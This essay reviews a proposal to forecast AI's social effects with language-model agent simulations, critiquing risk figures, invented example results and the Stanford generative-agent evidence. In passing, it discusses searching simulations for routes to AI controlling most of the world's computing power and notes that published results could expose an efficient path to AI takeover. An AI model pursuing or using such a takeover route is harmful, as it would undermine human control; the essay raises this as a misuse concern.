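
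This objection is much stronger about society than about AI itself. The four also doubt that trends in capability will hold, because chips, electricity, data and money are all limited. Those limits are real, but AI kept improving very quickly through 2026, so extending the trend was a better guide than expecting the limits to bite soon. (Many of these trends are exponential anyway, and look straight only on a logarithmic scale.)

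Social effects may be harder to extrapolate. In December 2024 a forecaster at the blog Planned Obsolescence recorded predictions for the end of 2025, and later found them somewhat too high on AI test scores and much too low on AI revenue. Revenue depends on what people and companies decide to do with AI, so the larger error there fits that view, though it is only one person's answer to one question.

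Second, they object to studies that track jobs or wages where AI use is high and treat the changes as AI's effect. Employment might also fall because of a hiring freeze, a smaller generation of young workers or a shift in what students choose to study. This caution is sound and standard, but a simulation doesn't remove the problem, since someone still has to decide how the simulated employers react to AI.

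The third objection is to bare risk figures such as a "1.6% chance of catastrophic AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most tasks). Jonas and colleagues ask which conditions would have to combine for the catastrophe to happen, and which of them people could change. They don't give a source for the number, but Bates arrived at the same figure in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry for an FTX Future Fund essay contest.

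Bates did supply the conditions. The essay divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, each depending on the ones before, and Bates asked 42 people how likely each step was. Multiplying their average answers gives

0.972 × 0.728 × 0.625 × 0.851 × 0.570 × 0.872 ≈ 0.187,

or 18.7%. The 1.6% comes from the same survey. According to the EA Forum copy of *Dissolving AI Risk*, it is the geometric mean of many synthetic forecasts, and a geometric mean gives very low values a lot of weight. If there are two equally likely worlds, one with a risk of 0.1% and the other with 40%, the ordinary average is about 20% but the geometric mean is 2%. Bates warns that "means are misleading" here, so the objection is unfair to the essay. It is fair to people who repeat the number without the rest.

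Lohn (2026) makes a more careful version of the same complaint in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. Lohn wants experts to divide their judgement into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean (0.25, 0.75, 0), which is a confident view, or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), which is almost complete ignorance. Asking two extra questions would distinguish these cases with very little effort, and would meet part of the third objection without a simulation.

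Jonas and colleagues criticise forecasts that depend on intuitions about what political leaders will do. They want predictions to be specific, dated and possible to prove wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that already asked people for such predictions. Explore Policy would also depend on guesses about political behaviour, because it has to simulate politicians.

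### How the simulation would work

The team proposes agent-based simulation, a computer model in which many simulated individuals act and react, and their behaviour produces group outcomes. The team would interview real people and have a language model play each of them. These agents would represent workers, companies, policymakers and marginalised communities, and would interact as conditions changed.

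The team would also map chains of preconditions. In their example, greater access to computing power, weak data protection and incentives to form monopolies together lead to mass surveillance. A government could break this chain by strengthening data protection, even if it couldn't estimate the probability of mass surveillance. That helps only if the map includes the other routes to mass surveillance, such as a state spying on its citizens without any monopoly.

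The team would then add a policy to the simulation, such as a universal basic income or a law that keeps data inside the country, and watch who adapts and who resists. They are most interested in the knock-on effects years later, which a short real-world trial would miss.

The simulation could also search for ways to reach a chosen outcome, such as AI controlling more than half of the world's computing power. The program would adjust policies and the agents' behaviour, keep the changes that brought the outcome closer, and repeat. This saves computing time because it skips irrelevant futures, but the search will also find the model's mistakes. If a flaw in the model makes simulated regulators believe everything a company tells them, the search may reach the outcome that way first, and the result would look like a discovery about the real world.

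*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) describes a more modest search. It combines public evaluations of policies, experts' cost estimates and a language model's ratings of how much harm each policy would prevent. A genetic algorithm then looks for good combinations by repeatedly mixing and altering the best candidates. The aim is to find options that deserve more study, which is much easier to defend than forecasting a whole society.

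### Two societies with invented results

The post's most detailed example compares how AI changes two societies of 5,000 people. Jonas and colleagues invented all the results to illustrate the method, and they state on the forum that the results are "not from real simulations". Huang's version on the project's site has the same figures under the heading "Simulation Examples", without that warning.

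Inequality in the table is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything.

| | Society A (equal) | Society B (unequal) |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality at the start | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Fast internet | Nearly everyone | 20% |
| Who runs the AI | Public services and co-operatives | Companies and the elite |
| AI adoption, first year | 85% | 35% |
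| Access to training, first year | 100% | 15% |
| Employment, years 1 to 3 | +5% | −15% |
| New businesses, years 1 to 3 | +12% | −8% |
| Change in inequality, years 3 to 5 | −0.05 | +0.12 |
| Social cohesion, years 3 to 5 | +18% | −32% |

In the story, Society A shortens its working week to between 32 and 35 hours, while Society B experiences mass job losses and "AI populism". The two diverge within 12 months, and their paths are locked in by year three. The authors conclude that a government should provide universal access to AI in the first six months, before an elite can capture it.

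The story is plausible, but the example wouldn't support that conclusion even if the numbers were real. The societies differ in wealth, public services, trust, internet access and ownership of AI, so nobody could tell which difference mattered, which is the paper's own second objection. A better test would be to give everyone in Society B fast internet, change nothing else, and run the simulation again.

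Society B's starting figures also contain a mistake. The authors write that its richest 10% own 70% of the wealth, which means the Gini coefficient for wealth must be at least 0.60. It would be exactly 0.60 only if wealth were divided equally within the top tenth and equally among everyone else. They may have confused income with wealth. The mistake does no harm in an illustration, but in a real simulation the starting figures affect everything that follows.

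### The evidence from Stanford

Kgomo and colleagues take their main technical evidence from two studies led by Joon Sung Park at Stanford University. The earlier one, *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), put 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each began as a one-paragraph description of a person's job and relationships. A language model controlled the characters using a record of their experiences, broader conclusions drawn from those memories, and plans for the day. The researchers told one character that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. Kgomo and colleagues report that over two days of game time, the news reached 13 characters and five came to the party.

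This was a striking result in 2023, but the researchers aimed for believable behaviour, which is a much lower standard than matching how a real town behaves. Characters sometimes failed to recall relevant memories, embellished them or spoke too formally. Jonas and colleagues overstate the result when they call the study a "technical validation" of social simulation.

They draw an even bigger conclusion from a 2005 accident in the online game *World of Warcraft*, which they think validates agent-based modelling. A disease escaped from one part of the game and spread among the players. Some players rushed to heal others, some stayed away and some spread it on purpose. But real people controlled the characters, so the episode shows that people react in surprising ways, not that language models would react the same way.

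The second Stanford study is much better evidence. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had a language model answer questions as each person. They compared the model's answers with the person's own on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered again two weeks later.

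Jonas and colleagues write that such agents "replicate 85% of real survey answers", which is wrong, and then give the correct term, "85% normalized accuracy". As *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) explains, the agents were 85% as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers. The calculation is

normalised accuracy = agent's match rate ÷ person's own match rate.

The 85% figure comes from the study's first version. In the current version, which uses a newer model, agents built from interviews matched 69.4% of people's answers, and people matched 79.5% of their own when asked again, which gives 69.4 ÷ 79.5 = 87%. Dividing the study's other scores by 79.5% shows how much of that 87% is easy to achieve.

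| Method | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Agent given age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Agent given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Agent given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone already scores 75%. The interviews close half of the gap between that method and how consistently people repeat their own answers. This is a real achievement, but the 85% score makes the result sound closer to a copy of a person than it is.

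The most worrying result for Explore Policy comes from five economic games with real payments, in which participants decided how much to share or whether to trust a stranger. Agents that had the interview and survey answers predicted these choices no better than agents that had only basic facts. Their average error was 0.29, compared with 0.27 for the basic agents and 0.21 for people repeating their own choices. The agents were also too rational. A simulation of AI and work depends on similar decisions, such as whether to accept lower pay or join a co-operative.

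### From survey answers to years of social change

If a simulation accurately predicts what people say today, that is good evidence that it can predict their answers to another survey, but weak evidence that it can predict how a society will change over several years. People change as they lose jobs, move or meet new people, and small errors can build up as simulated agents react to one another. In *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025), Li, Wu and colleagues argue that agents need reasoning that they can revise and researchers can trace, not just plausible behaviour.

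Even on surveys, AI simulations can be only slightly more accurate than simple methods. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports an error of 4.5% on new questions from familiar surveys, meaning that 4.5% of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real ones. The error was 5.1% for a conventional statistical model and 5.6% for the national figure alone.

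Simulations of interacting agents can still produce useful surprises. According to a summary by dyb in *AI bots simulation*, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg built a small social network of AI agents in 2025, and it formed echo chambers even though no algorithm recommended posts. They then tried six remedies, including showing posts in chronological order, but these brought modest gains at best and sometimes backfired. The experiment is close to the policy testing Kgomo's team has in mind. Its results are a good reason to try the same remedies on real users, though they don't show that the remedies would fail there.

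Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) explain why the real trial still matters. A simulator inherits hidden biases from the data used to calibrate it, and becomes less accurate as the world changes from what those data describe. Randomised experiments can reveal part of this error, but some will remain no matter how much more data people collect. Explore Policy would face an extreme form of this problem, because nobody has data from a society that has lived through the changes it is meant to forecast.

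Jonas and colleagues plan to check their simulations against history, including the *World of Warcraft* outbreak. That would be a useful start, but a language model's training data may already include accounts of the event. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that agents may repeat real events from their training data, and that in long runs their memory can get worse and their behaviour can become more alike. A fairer test would use events that happened after the model's training ended.

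The number of agents is no longer the main obstacle. The authors hoped to reach 10,000 or 100,000 agents, and *Conditional Endorsement* cites a simulation of basic income with more than 10,000. *S$^2$-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million simulated personas. But larger simulations don't make a ten-year forecast more believable unless the agents also change as people do.

### Conceded limits and safeguards

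The paper concedes much of this. It says that the agents don't learn as people do, that a simulation of 10 to 30 years could miss cultural shifts and rare, important events, and that interviews can't capture the full variety of people. It also says the number of interactions is likely to be a problem. A town of 400 agents has 79,800 possible pairs, while 100,000 agents have about five billion.

They worry about misuse too. A company could pick the runs that play down a risk, people could mistake a vivid story for a prediction, and only rich organisations might be able to afford large simulations. Their safeguards include:

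- anonymous interviews with consent, or volunteers' recorded *Minecraft* games as an alternative
- quotas for under-represented groups and checks for bias
- filters that reject malicious requests, with ethics boards to oversee them
- mandatory publication of all forecasts, and limits on commercial use
- open-source software and subsidised computing for non-profits

Some items on the list conflict. Releasing the software as open source lets anyone remove its filters, and publishing every result would mean publishing the most efficient route to an AI takeover if someone had searched for it. The authors describe the list as unfinished and ask for help with it.

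### What the team has built

The team next planned to build a virtual town of 200 to 400 agents based on interviews and run it for several simulated years. They wanted to vary the starting level of inequality and whether companies, co-operatives or public laboratories owned the AI. They don't appear to have built it. The project's site shows no town, and Exploratory Policy's blog lists no results from one.

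The team did release some smaller tools. In *Show HN*, posted on the technology discussion site Hacker News on 1 August 2025, jonas_kgomo (2025) introduced three demos: an adjustable diagram of causes and effects, a simulator of chain reactions, and a chatbot for policy questions. Kgomo asked which subjects to add and how to make the uncertainty easier to understand. The diagram can help people state their assumptions and see where they disagree. But its answers depend on the links someone has drawn, so it can't replace a simulated population whose reactions nobody wrote in advance.

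A week later, in *Causal Inference in Policy Design*, Huang (2025) described a two-part system that would generate policy ideas and then estimate their effects on different groups. Huang presented the system as an aid to human judgement, a more realistic aim than the long-range forecasts in the original post.

### A record of 2025

The other post on Kgomo's forum page, *Things Going Surprisingly Well in AI (2025 Review)*, introduces Frontier 2025, a list of 50 developments in African AI, including data sets, research papers, working systems, partnerships and policies.

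The first of its three themes is that African communities have begun to build and govern their own language data, including collections with thousands of hours of speech. The second is AI's spread into physical services, such as weather forecasts for places with few measurements and tools that help diagnose disease. The third is government, where general principles have started to turn into strategies and institutions. The review also covers the people who label data for AI companies, and warns that Africa's young workers could end up mainly doing this kind of work instead of designing the systems.

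A list of successes can't show how often African AI projects succeed, because it leaves out the failures. The review acknowledges that many important efforts are missing and that some entries "will age poorly". It would be more useful for Explore Policy if the team returned to the same 50 projects each year and recorded which ones people still used, since a simulation of AI's spread needs to be checked against real outcomes.
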